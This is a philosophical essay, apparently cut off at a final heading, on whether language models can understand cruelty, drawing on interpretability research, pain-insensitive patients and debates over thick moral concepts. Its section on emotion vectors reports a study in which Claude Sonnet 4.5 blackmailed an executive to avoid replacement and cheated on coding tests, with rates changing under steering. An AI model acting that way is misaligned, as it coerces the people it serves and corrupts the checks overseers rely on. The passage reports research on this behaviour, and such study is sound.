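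Blind and sighted people differ partly in how they organise what they know. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* describes an experiment in which blind and sighted participants silently acted out words. For "banana", people in both groups might mime peeling one, but sighted people more often went on to outline its shape. The two groups shared most of their knowledge and differed in fine detail, above all about animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also disagreed about how similar various birds are. This needn't mean that the blind participants understood birds less well. Experts and people who live close to nature also rely less on animals' looks, and more on their behaviour and habitat, than most city dwellers do.

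If cruelty works like this, a text-trained model should do best on the kinds that writers spell out. Novelists and courts describe beatings at length. They say less about small cruelties, such as a slight pause before "because of you", which readers can fill in from experience. A model might therefore understand striking forms of cruelty better than everyday ones.

The comparison between blind people and language models is limited. Blind people can hear and touch, and they have spent their lives among the things other people describe to them. Their knowledge shows that language can fill one gap in an otherwise full experience of the world. A model trained only on text has no such experience to connect words to. For understanding cruelty, the missing part may be feeling, which blind people have as much as anyone.

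### Concepts, facts and principles inside a model

In reply to the sceptics, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick has also argued that researchers should settle these disputes by studying models' representations and not by thought experiment alone, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Beckmann and Queloz (2025), is the fullest attempt to say what researchers should look for. Beckmann and Queloz start from Wittgenstein's idea that understanding consists in seeing connections. They distinguish conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled understanding, each of which builds on the one before, and say what kind of internal structure would be evidence of each.

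Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which one thing appears. The evidence for it in a language model is a feature, which is a direction in the model's activations that responds to a thing however it is presented. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature responded to the bridge's name, indirect descriptions of it, mentions in several languages, and photographs, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

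Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that last step. A representation of the bridge must affect what the model says about it and also help explain why the model gets such things right. A feature for cruelty would have to pass the same tests. It would respond to the older boy's lie, a flogging in a naval novel and a French court report, but not to the vet's needle, and changing it would change the model's judgements about cruelty.

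State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts. Some of these facts are fixed in the weights, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. Others change as a text goes on. The best evidence that language models track these changing facts comes from Othello, a board game in which a single move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games with an opening they had kept out of its training. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations.

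Li and colleagues then altered the activations so that they represented a black disc as white. The model began to choose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, so it had been using its internal board to choose moves. To follow the dog story, a model would need to keep a similar record of where the dog is and which brother knows, and update that record when the vet rings.

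Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. The evidence for it is a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a general procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12, so 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

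Taking the network apart showed that it turned each number *a* into an angle, *a*/113 of a full circle. It then combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. Going past a full circle brings the angle back to the start, so the sums wrap round without a separate step. The network did this on five circles at different speeds, because a single circle would score 12 and 14 nearly as high as 13.

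A moral counterpart would be a single procedure that handles every excuse, whether the older boy misheard, acted under threat or was talking in his sleep. The clearest examples in Beckmann and Queloz come from arithmetic and games, where everybody agrees on the right answer. It is harder to know what to look for with cruelty, because philosophers haven't agreed on the rule.

Beckmann and Queloz don't think that models understand things the way people do. A model ends up with many mechanisms for the same task, some good and some bad, and runs them side by side. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that put the answer at roughly 92 and others that worked out its final digits, and together they gave 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other. People take shortcuts too, but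 Beckmann and Queloz believe that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that cover many cases. This may overstate people's abilities a little, at least about morals, where most of us would struggle to state the principles behind our verdicts.

### Moral concepts inside models

Researchers have trained probes for toxic language, harmful requests and many other morally relevant things. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked how a model's moral concepts relate to one another, which is closer to what conceptual-role theory is about. The study uses six categories from moral foundations theory, the psychological theory that moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation, and liberty and oppression.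 Cruelty falls mostly under harm, while deception falls under both cheating and betrayal.

For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson used 40 pairs of sentences, 32 to train a probe and 8 to test it. Each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model, so it had no post-training on what an assistant should approve of. Each trained probe gives a direction in the model's activations. The similarity of two directions is measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

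The six moral directions are mostly distinct but have something in common. The mean cosine between them was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. They would nearly coincide if the model had only a general sense that a text is about morality, and would be close to right angles if it had six unrelated categories. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, the same procedure gave 0.013, or about 89 degrees, so those directions lack this common element. The result was similar in a larger model and in one with a different architecture, both from the same developer.

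The common component also appeared early in training. The mean cosine was 0.06 in the untrained network. It reached 0.31 after 2,000 steps, when the probes were still only 87% accurate, and peaked at 0.34 after 5,000. It then fell to 0.29 over the next 31,000 steps as the foundations slowly became more distinct.

These numbers come from very few sentences. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training sentences, and a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. The psychologists group care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping in the model, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity. But there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the test couldn't have reached the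 usual standard of significance whatever the model had learned.

A more important limit is that moral sentences tend to be more upsetting than neutral ones, so the common component may only track how terrible things are. If so, it would respond to a flood that drowns a family's dog, where nobody has done anything wrong, as it responds to the older boy. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the obvious check of training probes on sentences that are emotional but not moral.

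Reblitz-Richardson also tried dilemmas that set two foundations against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. About 12% of the direction for a typical dilemma lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with about 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a sign that the model represents the conflict itself. The evidence for that is thin, because much of the other 88% may just reflect that the dilemmas read like little stories and the other sentences didn't.

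In a second study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used bigger models and more text. They examined five of the foundations in seven base models and the seven assistants built from them. They built each direction by contrasting about 200 short scenarios with examples of the other foundations or with breaches of convention. That makes emotional charge a less likely explanation, at least where the contrast was with other moral wrongs. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every base model, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the baseline, though the weakest did so only a little better than chance. Post-training therefore didn't create the directions, though it made some stronger and others weaker.

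Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. In one Llama model, some care-related features tracked physical suffering and others tracked emotional distress. Shklar and Nell disagreed about how to weigh the two.

Both studies test whether a model distinguishes broad kinds of moral concern, but neither tests the connections in the dog story. A model could tell harm from cheating every time and still ignore whether the older boy meant what he did.

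### Whether models use what probes find

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that a probe can find a concept that the model never uses. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the example of a climate simulation. A suitable classifier could pick out the jet streams from its numbers, but nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. People can also have knowledge that they don't apply. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups.

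Altering the discs answered the objection for Othello, but the evidence on moral concepts is less complete. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction for one foundation from the 7-billion-weight model, which disturbed text about that foundation more than text about the others. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. Reblitz-Richardson treats these results as preliminary because the study didn't compare them with the effect of random directions, and the largest effects came at strengths far outside the model's normal range.

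Yu and colleagues also steered all fourteen models along each of the five directions while the models filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell steadily with the strength of the steering. In a test on four models, steering with the ten sparse features that best matched each foundation worked better than steering along the original direction in 17 of 20 cases.

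These directions do affect models' answers, so the simplest form of the objection fails, but exactly what they affect is less clear. The questionnaire measures how strongly someone endorses a value, and a model that rates suffering as more important may be no better at telling a boy who lied from one who misheard. Steering also shifted the models' answers about their political ideology, so a direction for authority, for example, probably represents more than one concept.

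Conceptual-role theory requires a test closer to the Othello experiment. Researchers would find the model's representation of what the older boy believes and switch it from "the dog is at the vet" to "the dog has gone", without changing the story's words. If the right connections between concepts are in place, the model should stop calling him a liar but still say that his brother is sad. Switching the representation of the dog's breed should change neither answer.

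Even a model that passed might not use the concept every time. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. Beckmann and Queloz report that a model more readily accepts a valid argument that apples are fruits than an equally valid one that some apples are institutions. Similarly, a model might correctly represent the older boy's intention and use it to judge him in most stories, but still call him cruel in another just because somebody is crying.

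## The view that understanding cruelty requires having felt something

Even if a model did use the older boy's intention, his brother's false belief and the guilt caused by "because of you" to reach the right verdict every time, some philosophers would say that it didn't understand what was cruel about the lie. Every definition of cruelty from Montaigne to Nell mentions suffering, and suffering matters because of how it feels. Something that has never felt anything might know that people try hard to avoid the younger boy's state, and know all the ways they do it, but it wouldn't know why.

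Philosophers call what is missing phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Understanding cruelty presumably requires a particular kind of phenomenal consciousness, often called sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. A being that experienced colours but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be hardly better placed to understand cruelty than one with no experience at all.

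### Mary's first toothache

The best-known argument that facts can't replace experience is about colour. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about light, eyes and brains but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Jackson thought that when she first saw something red, she would learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he inferred that some facts aren't physical. He later gave up that conclusion, but the argument about cruelty depends only on the claim that she learns something.

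Now suppose that Mary has never felt pain, fear, grief or shame either. She can name the nerve fibres involved in toothache and has read every novel that describes it. Then one of her own teeth starts to hurt. She already knew that torturers had drilled people's teeth and that this was cruel, but she seems to learn only now what they were doing to their victims. A language model that feels nothing has read most of the same novels and is in Mary's position before the toothache.

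The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied to Jackson that Mary gains new abilities but learns no new fact. She can now remember seeing red, imagine it, and recognise the experience when she has it again. On this view, knowing what something is like resembles knowing how to ride a bicycle. Someone could know every fact about bicycles and still fall off one.

If that is right, something that has never been hurt could know every truth about toothache, including why it is wrong to cause one, and would lack only the abilities to remember, recognise and imagine pain. It would have no use for the first two, since it has no pains to remember or recognise. But people use imagination to judge what others are going through. The boys' mother can estimate how bad the evening was by picturing herself at six, hearing the same sentence. If people depend on this, anyone who can't do it should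 make mistakes about harms that nobody has described to them, unless they have another way to reach the same answer. Researchers can test this prediction about performance.

Jackson's defenders reply that Mary also learns a fact about what other people were experiencing all along. In the pain version, she would learn something about every cruel act in history. Philosophers have argued over this for more than forty years without settling it.

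### Moral emotions and moral zombies

The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno makes a similar argument about moral wrongness, which Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes as neo-sentimentalist. In neo-sentimentalist theories, judging an act wrong partly means judging that certain emotions would be fitting, such as guilt in the person who did it and anger in everyone else. Rodogno concludes that nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly without having learned when such emotions are appropriate, and that learning this requires having felt them.

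Rodogno draws an analogy with a blind woman who has a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can call a tomato red and draw most of the inferences that sighted people draw. But Rodogno thinks she can't understand why some colours are associated with calm or tiredness, because the association depends on how the colours look. Likewise, a model may say that the older boy ought to feel guilty, but in his view, if it has never felt a moral emotion, it doesn't understand this any more than the blind woman understands why a blue bedroom is restful.

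The philosopher Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but feels nothing. Véliz holds that without sentience, algorithms can't respond to moral reasons. When people consider doing something, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause and feel moved by the reasons for and against it.

Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, only some sense of what pleasure and pain are. This makes her position harder to refute than one that demands matching experience. She can accept that a judge who has never been kidnapped understands that a kidnapping was cruel, because the judge has been frightened and lonely and can draw on those feelings. On her view, something that has never felt anything lacks this basis for understanding cruelty.

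### Semler's case against the requirement

Semler argues that consciousness isn't necessary for being a moral agent, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what they do. Two parts of the argument, one about having moral concepts and one about moral understanding, are relevant to understanding cruelty.

On Semler's functional account, having a concept means being able to use it appropriately and accurately. This requires more than labeling familiar examples. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell moral rules from conventions, and so see that lying is wrong in a way that eating with one's elbows on the table isn't. Semler doesn't claim that today's AI systems meet this standard.

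Semler divides the concept of pain into a first-personal part, what pain feels like, and a third-personal part, used to think about other people's pain. A being with only the third-personal part would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes their behaviour. Semler concedes that this being wouldn't have the full concept. But nobody has the whole of any concept, and Semler thinks the third-personal part would be enough for the being to know its obligations.

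Semler gives a similar answer to Rodogno. The blind woman can't make some inferences about red, but it is implausible that she lacks the concept altogether. Most people in the debate about Mary assume she has the concept of red even before she leaves her room. The blind woman can also learn that blue makes people calm, and might infer that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Semler adds that a zombie would use "wrong" exactly as humans do. That is true by definition, but a language model isn't a duplicate of any human, so researchers have to find out how well it uses the word.

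For moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why the lie in the dog story was cruel can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can reach the verdict from the reasons and supply the reasons when given the verdict, and they can do both for a similar case. The list does not include feeling anything. The six abilities are close to the second of the four ordinary meanings of understanding, which is being able to explain why a case falls under a concept.

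Semler then considers the view that grasping why cruelty matters requires some experience. Ordinary sadness doesn't teach anyone what depression is like, and a depressed person might resent the suggestion that it does. Nobody knows what it is like for an octopus to suffer, but people understand that hurting one is wrong, and why. A man can understand the moral significance of how colleagues treat a woman at work, and Semler thinks that denying this would excuse him too easily. Semler also quotes the philosopher Dror, who argues that the fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how much, matters more than exactly how it felt.

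These examples count against the view that understanding requires matching experience, but they count less against Véliz's view, because everybody in them has felt something. People may think it wrong to hurt an octopus because they know from their own experience that pain is bad and suppose that the octopus feels some version of it. Semler acknowledges that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, and so asks the other side to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough and what a small sample of feeling would add.

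One possible answer is that feeling pain changes how a person knows that it is bad. Someone with a headache doesn't need to be told, but a being without feelings has to take it on trust, as a person with no sense of smell does when told that the milk has gone off. She may throw the milk away every time she should, but if her family lied to her about it, she couldn't check. Similarly, if the people who wrote a model's training text claimed that some group's pain didn't matter, the model would have no pain of its own to check the claim against. Having felt pain is an unreliable safeguard, though. Into the 1980s, surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors, who had all felt pain themselves, doubted that babies felt it as adults do.

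### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. In *The Stuff of Superheroes*, one of them, Paul, recalls breaking his own fingers as a child because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner. He says he has trouble empathising with people in pain: "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself."

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested whether this is true of such people in general by comparing twelve patients with a large group of people who feel pain normally. According to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study, the patients showed no discomfort and didn't wince or pull away when the researchers pricked, pinched or pressed them hard, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

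In one test, the patients and a control group read descriptions of events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated from 1 to 10 how painful each would be for someone else. The two groups' ratings didn't differ. The patients also judged pain from facial expressions about as well as the control group did.

The results were different for video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar and a woman falling forward on a treadmill. The clips didn't show the injured people's faces or include their cries. The patients gave lower ratings than the control group, disagreed with one another more, and had weaker unpleasant reactions.

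The ability reply to Jackson roughly predicts this pattern. People talk a lot about dentists, so the patients had probably learned how bad drilling is, and they could tell from a pained face that someone was hurt. A silent fall offers neither clue, so the viewer has to work out how much it hurt. People who have felt pain can perhaps do this by imagining the fall happening to them.

Some patients still judged others' pain well. Danziger and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure everyone's emotional empathy, the tendency to share other people's feelings. The two groups had similar scores overall. Among the patients, but not the controls, these scores correlated strongly with how much pain they attributed to others, both from faces and from the clips. The researchers concluded that people who can't feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to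 compensate. With only twelve patients, the strength of that correlation is uncertain, and the study could easily have missed small differences in the first two tests.

In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 control participants. *Brain-imaging technique can be used to assess empathy*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes two experiments, one with pictures of body parts in painful situations and the other with faces in pain. In both, participants had to imagine how the person felt. The patients showed normal responses in the anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that respond both to a person's own pain and to the sight of someone else's. The researchers had expected less activity there in the patients.

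The groups did differ in regions along the midline of the brain that people use to take another's perspective. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity there, while in the control group activity had little to do with empathy. Danziger told Science News, for *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, that patients' empathy is "far from automatic". The patients appear to need effort to empathize, while other people do so more directly.

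The normal responses in the two pain regions don't show that the patients shared the pain they saw. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions proposals that these regions respond to anything important, painful or not. Reviews describe the patients differently. *The Anatomy of Suffering* cites their blunted responses to other people's pain, while *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* emphasises that images of injuries distress them. Both may be right, since the patients in the 2006 study reacted less strongly than others to the clips but may still have felt something.

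The result most relevant to language models is that the patients did as well as anyone when the information came in words. But these patients have felt other things, such as sadness and fear, and Danziger suggests that they may relate the physical pain they see to emotional pain they have felt. The studies therefore show that people can often judge a kind of pain they have never had, as Véliz would expect. Testing her claim would require a subject that has never felt anything. A person like that is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, but a language model can, and it may never have felt anything.

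### Emotion vectors in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They had the model write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as someone's teenage diary appearing online, for a total of about 205,000.

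The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over all its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text, because these could add noise. They called the resulting direction for each emotion an emotion vector.

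The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotion words. For example, the "sad" vector activated on a message that didn't mention sadness, from a user whose dog had died that morning. In a stricter test, a user wrote that they felt great, had just taken some Tylenol and wanted help getting more. The versions of the message differed only in the dose, which was harmless enough at 1,000 milligrams but could be fatal at 8,000. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially just before the model's reply. The user sounded equally cheerful in both versions, so the difference had to come from what the model had learned about the drug.

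The vectors also had a structure similar to that of human emotions. The largest difference among them, which accounted for 26% of their variation, ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next largest, at 15%, roughly separated intense emotions from quiet ones. In an earlier study, people had rated 45 of the same emotions. The first difference had a correlation of 0.81 with their ratings of pleasantness, and the second had one of 0.66 with their ratings of intensity, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

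Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a much simpler language system might show the same structure. Like the geometry of colour, the structure is good evidence that the model has learned how feelings are related, but Mary also knew how they are related before she had a toothache.

The researchers tested whether the model keeps different people's emotions apart by using dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to the first, for the other person's. A model reading the dog story could therefore represent the older boy's satisfaction separately from his brother's misery, and it is his satisfaction at that misery that makes him cruel. The same two sets worked for a user, the Assistant, and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. In humans, by contrast,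 being sad is very different from knowing that a neighbour is sad.

The vectors also affected what the model did. In one experiment, it played an email assistant that learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical size of the model's activations raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting that vector lowered it to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also lowered the rate to zero, while subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

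In another experiment, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector, and about 70% when they strongly increased it. In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. Other vectors had less predictable effects. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, while adding a large dose of "angry" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage.

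Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains why a vector made from stories about other people can change the model's own conduct by comparing the model to a method actor. The model writes the Assistant's lines much as it writes those of any other character, so if it represents the Assistant as desperate, the Assistant does what desperate characters do. This explanation doesn't require the model to feel anything, but it doesn't rule feelings out either. A complete account of Mary's nerves might likewise explain why she clutched her jaw without mentioning that it hurt.

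Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the patterns don't imply subjective experience. They also point out that people's emotions last, so someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state in the model and didn't find a convincing one. They may have missed one, or the model may manage without one by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

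### Whether the vectors amount to emotions

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" goes too far. They argue that emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in light of a person's concerns, and reorganising how the person deals with it. When someone is frightened, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their body gets ready to act. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the fear.

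They find some evidence of the first function in Claude, which detects emotional significance flexibly. But they object to treating one consistent vector as evidence of one emotion, because in human brain studies the same emotion goes with different patterns of activity in different people and on different occasions. To them, a fear vector that is always the same looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means. This conclusion is plausible, but the consistency is weak evidence for it, because averaging the model's activations over 1,200 stories about fear will produce a single direction however much they vary from story to story.

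On the second function, Goldenberg and Gross say that the vectors influence Claude's output as any other feature of the context would, without narrowing its attention or lastingly changing how it processes information. They are right that Sofroniew and colleagues didn't demonstrate such changes. But that study mostly measured what the model wrote and chose, so it leaves open whether the "terrified" vector also changes which parts of a message the model draws on. Steering did make some of the model's reasoning more frantic, and steering it strongly toward anger seemed to disrupt its planning. But the researchers kept adding the vector in those experiments, so any persistence in the effects came from the continued steering.

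Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a model had emotions if its emotion representations caused lasting changes across several kinds of processing. They don't require a body or conscious feeling. They think a crowd facing a threat can have a collective fear that belongs to no single body. So a model might have emotions in their sense without ever having felt anything, and such a model wouldn't satisfy Véliz or Rodogno.

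### The kind of understanding at stake

Knowing what it is like to be treated cruelly is the only one of the four meanings of "understanding" that clearly requires feeling. If a model has never felt anything, it lacks this knowledge, however well it writes about being treated cruelly. Nobody knows whether any model has felt anything, and the emotion vectors can't settle the question.

Véliz and Rodogno would also deny that such a model can fully grasp why cruelty is wrong. The evidence gives them limited support. Patients who have never felt pain judge it well from descriptions, and Hills's six abilities don't obviously require feeling. But the patients have trouble with silent accidents, which suggests that a model could underestimate a harm that nobody in its training text had complained about. A model could still use the word "cruel" correctly, and being moved by cruelty is separate from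 knowing how it feels.

The argument has much less force for deception, because being deceived has no special feeling of its own while it lasts.

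## The view that understanding cruelty requires caring about it

A person can know what pain feels like and not mind when other people are in it. Regan's indifferently cruel people may be like this. Some philosophers would say that such people don't fully understand cruelty, because part of understanding it is being against it. If so, a language model with feelings still wouldn't fully understand cruelty unless it also cared what happened to the younger boy.

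The best-known argument for this view is about how people know which acts to call cruel.

### Thick concepts and the outsider

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), introduced the term "thick" for concepts that, like cruelty, both describe and evaluate. His examples included brutality, gratitude and the lie. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate an act without describing it much. Williams thought that how we apply thick concepts depends on the facts, and that the concepts then guide what we do. People who called the vet cruel for using a needle would have got the facts wrong. When an act is cruel, that usually gives someone a reason to act, as the boys' cruelty gives their mother a reason to step in.

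The philosopher R. M. Hare held that the word "cruel" combines a description, which determines what the word applies to, with a condemnation. On his view, someone could in principle remove the condemnation and keep the description, leaving a neutral word for exactly the same acts. A person with no objection to cruelty could use that word as well as anyone.

John McDowell argued in 1981 that this can't be right. He imagined an outsider who doesn't share a community's moral outlook and tries to learn one of its words by noticing where people apply it. Adapted to cruelty, the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* runs roughly as follows:

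1. If "cruel" were a neutral description plus a condemnation, an outsider could learn exactly which acts are cruel without understanding why anyone condemns them.
2. An outsider couldn't do this.
3. So "cruel" isn't a neutral description plus a condemnation.

To learn which acts are cruel, the outsider has to classify new cases correctly and notice when she has made a mistake, not just remember old examples.

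The reason for the second step is that cruel acts seem to have nothing in common except what is bad about them. Suppose the outsider has heard people call a flogging cruel, and also a whispered "because of you", and a nurse's leaving the call bell just out of a patient's reach. The same people don't call a root canal cruel, though physically the flogging is more like a root canal than like leaving the bell out of reach. The outsider can't identify the cruel acts as those that cause suffering for no good reason, because "good reason" is itself an evaluation. Philosophers call this lack of a shared non-evaluative feature shapelessness. Margaret Little applied the point to cruelty, arguing that we would struggle to say what its many forms share without relying on our understanding of cruelty.

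McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to add two, gets to 1,000, and continues with 1,004 and 1,008, insisting he is still doing the same thing. No list of examples can prove him wrong, because any list fits more than one rule. People continue the series the same way because they find the same steps natural. On McDowell's view, people agree about new cases of cruelty because they see the same point in condemning the old ones.

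According to *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011), Williams said he first heard the idea from Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot in a seminar in the 1950s. Murdoch thought that seeing other people accurately takes moral effort. In her best-known example, a woman considers her daughter-in-law vulgar and childish. The woman suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, looks again, and comes to see the girl as unaffected and youthful, although the girl hasn't changed. If Murdoch is right, someone who cares about nobody can be expected to keep misjudging people, however much they know.

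### Replies to the outsider argument

Hare conceded that English rarely has neutral equivalents for thick words, but he thought we could make them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* (2016) reports his suggestion that a speaker can put "rude" in scare quotes, or say it in a certain tone, to keep the description without the disapproval. This shows that people can drop the evaluation once they know where the word applies. McDowell denied that they could have learned where it applies without the evaluation, and Hare's suggestion doesn't show that they could.

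Simon Blackburn instead kept description and attitude apart, but allowed the attitude to help decide what a word applies to. His example is people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not sneer at Pavarotti, because they admire his singing too much, so the word said with a sneer doesn't apply to everyone who is fat.

Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka hold that the meaning of words like "just" includes an evaluation and leaves part of the description unspecified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has some features as a distribution, which the word doesn't specify, that make any distribution with those features good. Similarly, calling an act "cruel" might mean saying that it is bad and that something about the suffering it involves makes any act like it bad. An outsider who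 knew only the descriptive part would know that cruelty has to do with suffering, but not which acts are cruel.

Roberts concludes that the outsider argument refutes Hare's version but not these two accounts. That result is important for the study of meaning, but it doesn't help an uncaring learner much, because on either account anyone who wants to apply "cruel" to new cases has to know what counts as bad. Neither account settles whether she has to think those things are bad herself or only know that other people do.

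Williams thought an outsider could understand a moral term without sharing the values behind it, as long as she could imagine holding them. For example, an anthropologist who sees nothing wrong with sex before marriage can still learn to predict which couples a village will call unchaste. She has to imagine minding it, rather than treat the word as a strange way of sorting neutral facts. But she can do this and take part in the villagers' discussions without coming to share their view.

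Williams compares the anthropologist's position to that of an outsider who knows a school's slang. Suppose the pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds" and only they are allowed to use the name. An outsider can't properly say, "Robertson is at Weeds," but she can say that Smith, a pupil, said so and that what Smith said is true. Likewise, the anthropologist can tell when the villagers are using their word correctly, though she wouldn't use it herself.

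In *Thickness and Theory*, Scanlon (2003) agrees that people have to grasp the evaluative point of a thick concept to see where it applies. He adds that even after someone has shown that a judgement expresses a genuine moral requirement, we can still ask why we should care about it. That question wouldn't make sense if seeing the point already meant caring.

Williams's observer is a serious problem for the view that understanding cruelty requires caring about it. But she has values of her own, and she can imagine minding about chastity because she minds about other things, such as honesty or her children's safety. So it could still be true that only someone who cares about something or other can understand what others care about. This weaker requirement is similar to the one Véliz makes about feeling.

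### What a model's success would show

A language model that correctly recognises new cases of cruelty doesn't refute McDowell, because it isn't the kind of outsider he had in mind, one who can't engage with the community's outlook even in imagination. The model learns from text in which people explain what outrages them, make excuses and argue over hard cases. To predict that text well, it has to work out what an outraged person would say next.

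A model might classify new cases of cruelty correctly in at least three ways. First, it might have found a neutral pattern in cruel acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a pattern could exist without being part of what the word means, just as water turned out to be H₂O. A network with billions of weights might pick up a pattern too complicated for anyone to state. Second, the model might have learned what people object to without objecting to it, like Williams's anthropologist. Third, it might actually care about cruelty. Only the first would count against McDowell's view, and a high score on new cases can't show which of the three is responsible.

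Researchers could learn more by using invented words. Suppose two imaginary villages both use the word "brell" for the same ten acts. One village objects to these acts because they humiliate people, and the other because they waste food. A model that has read the examples and the reasons should give a different answer for each village when asked whether an eleventh act, such as mocking a beggar, is "brell". If it does, it is using the villages' reasons, since the ten examples are the same. Its answers still wouldn't show that it shared either village's concern.

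McDowell's view would get more direct support if a model recognized the cruelty of floggings and insults but missed it in cases like the cheerful lie about the dead dog. The model would probably have been following resemblances between cases without understanding what makes them cruel.

### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

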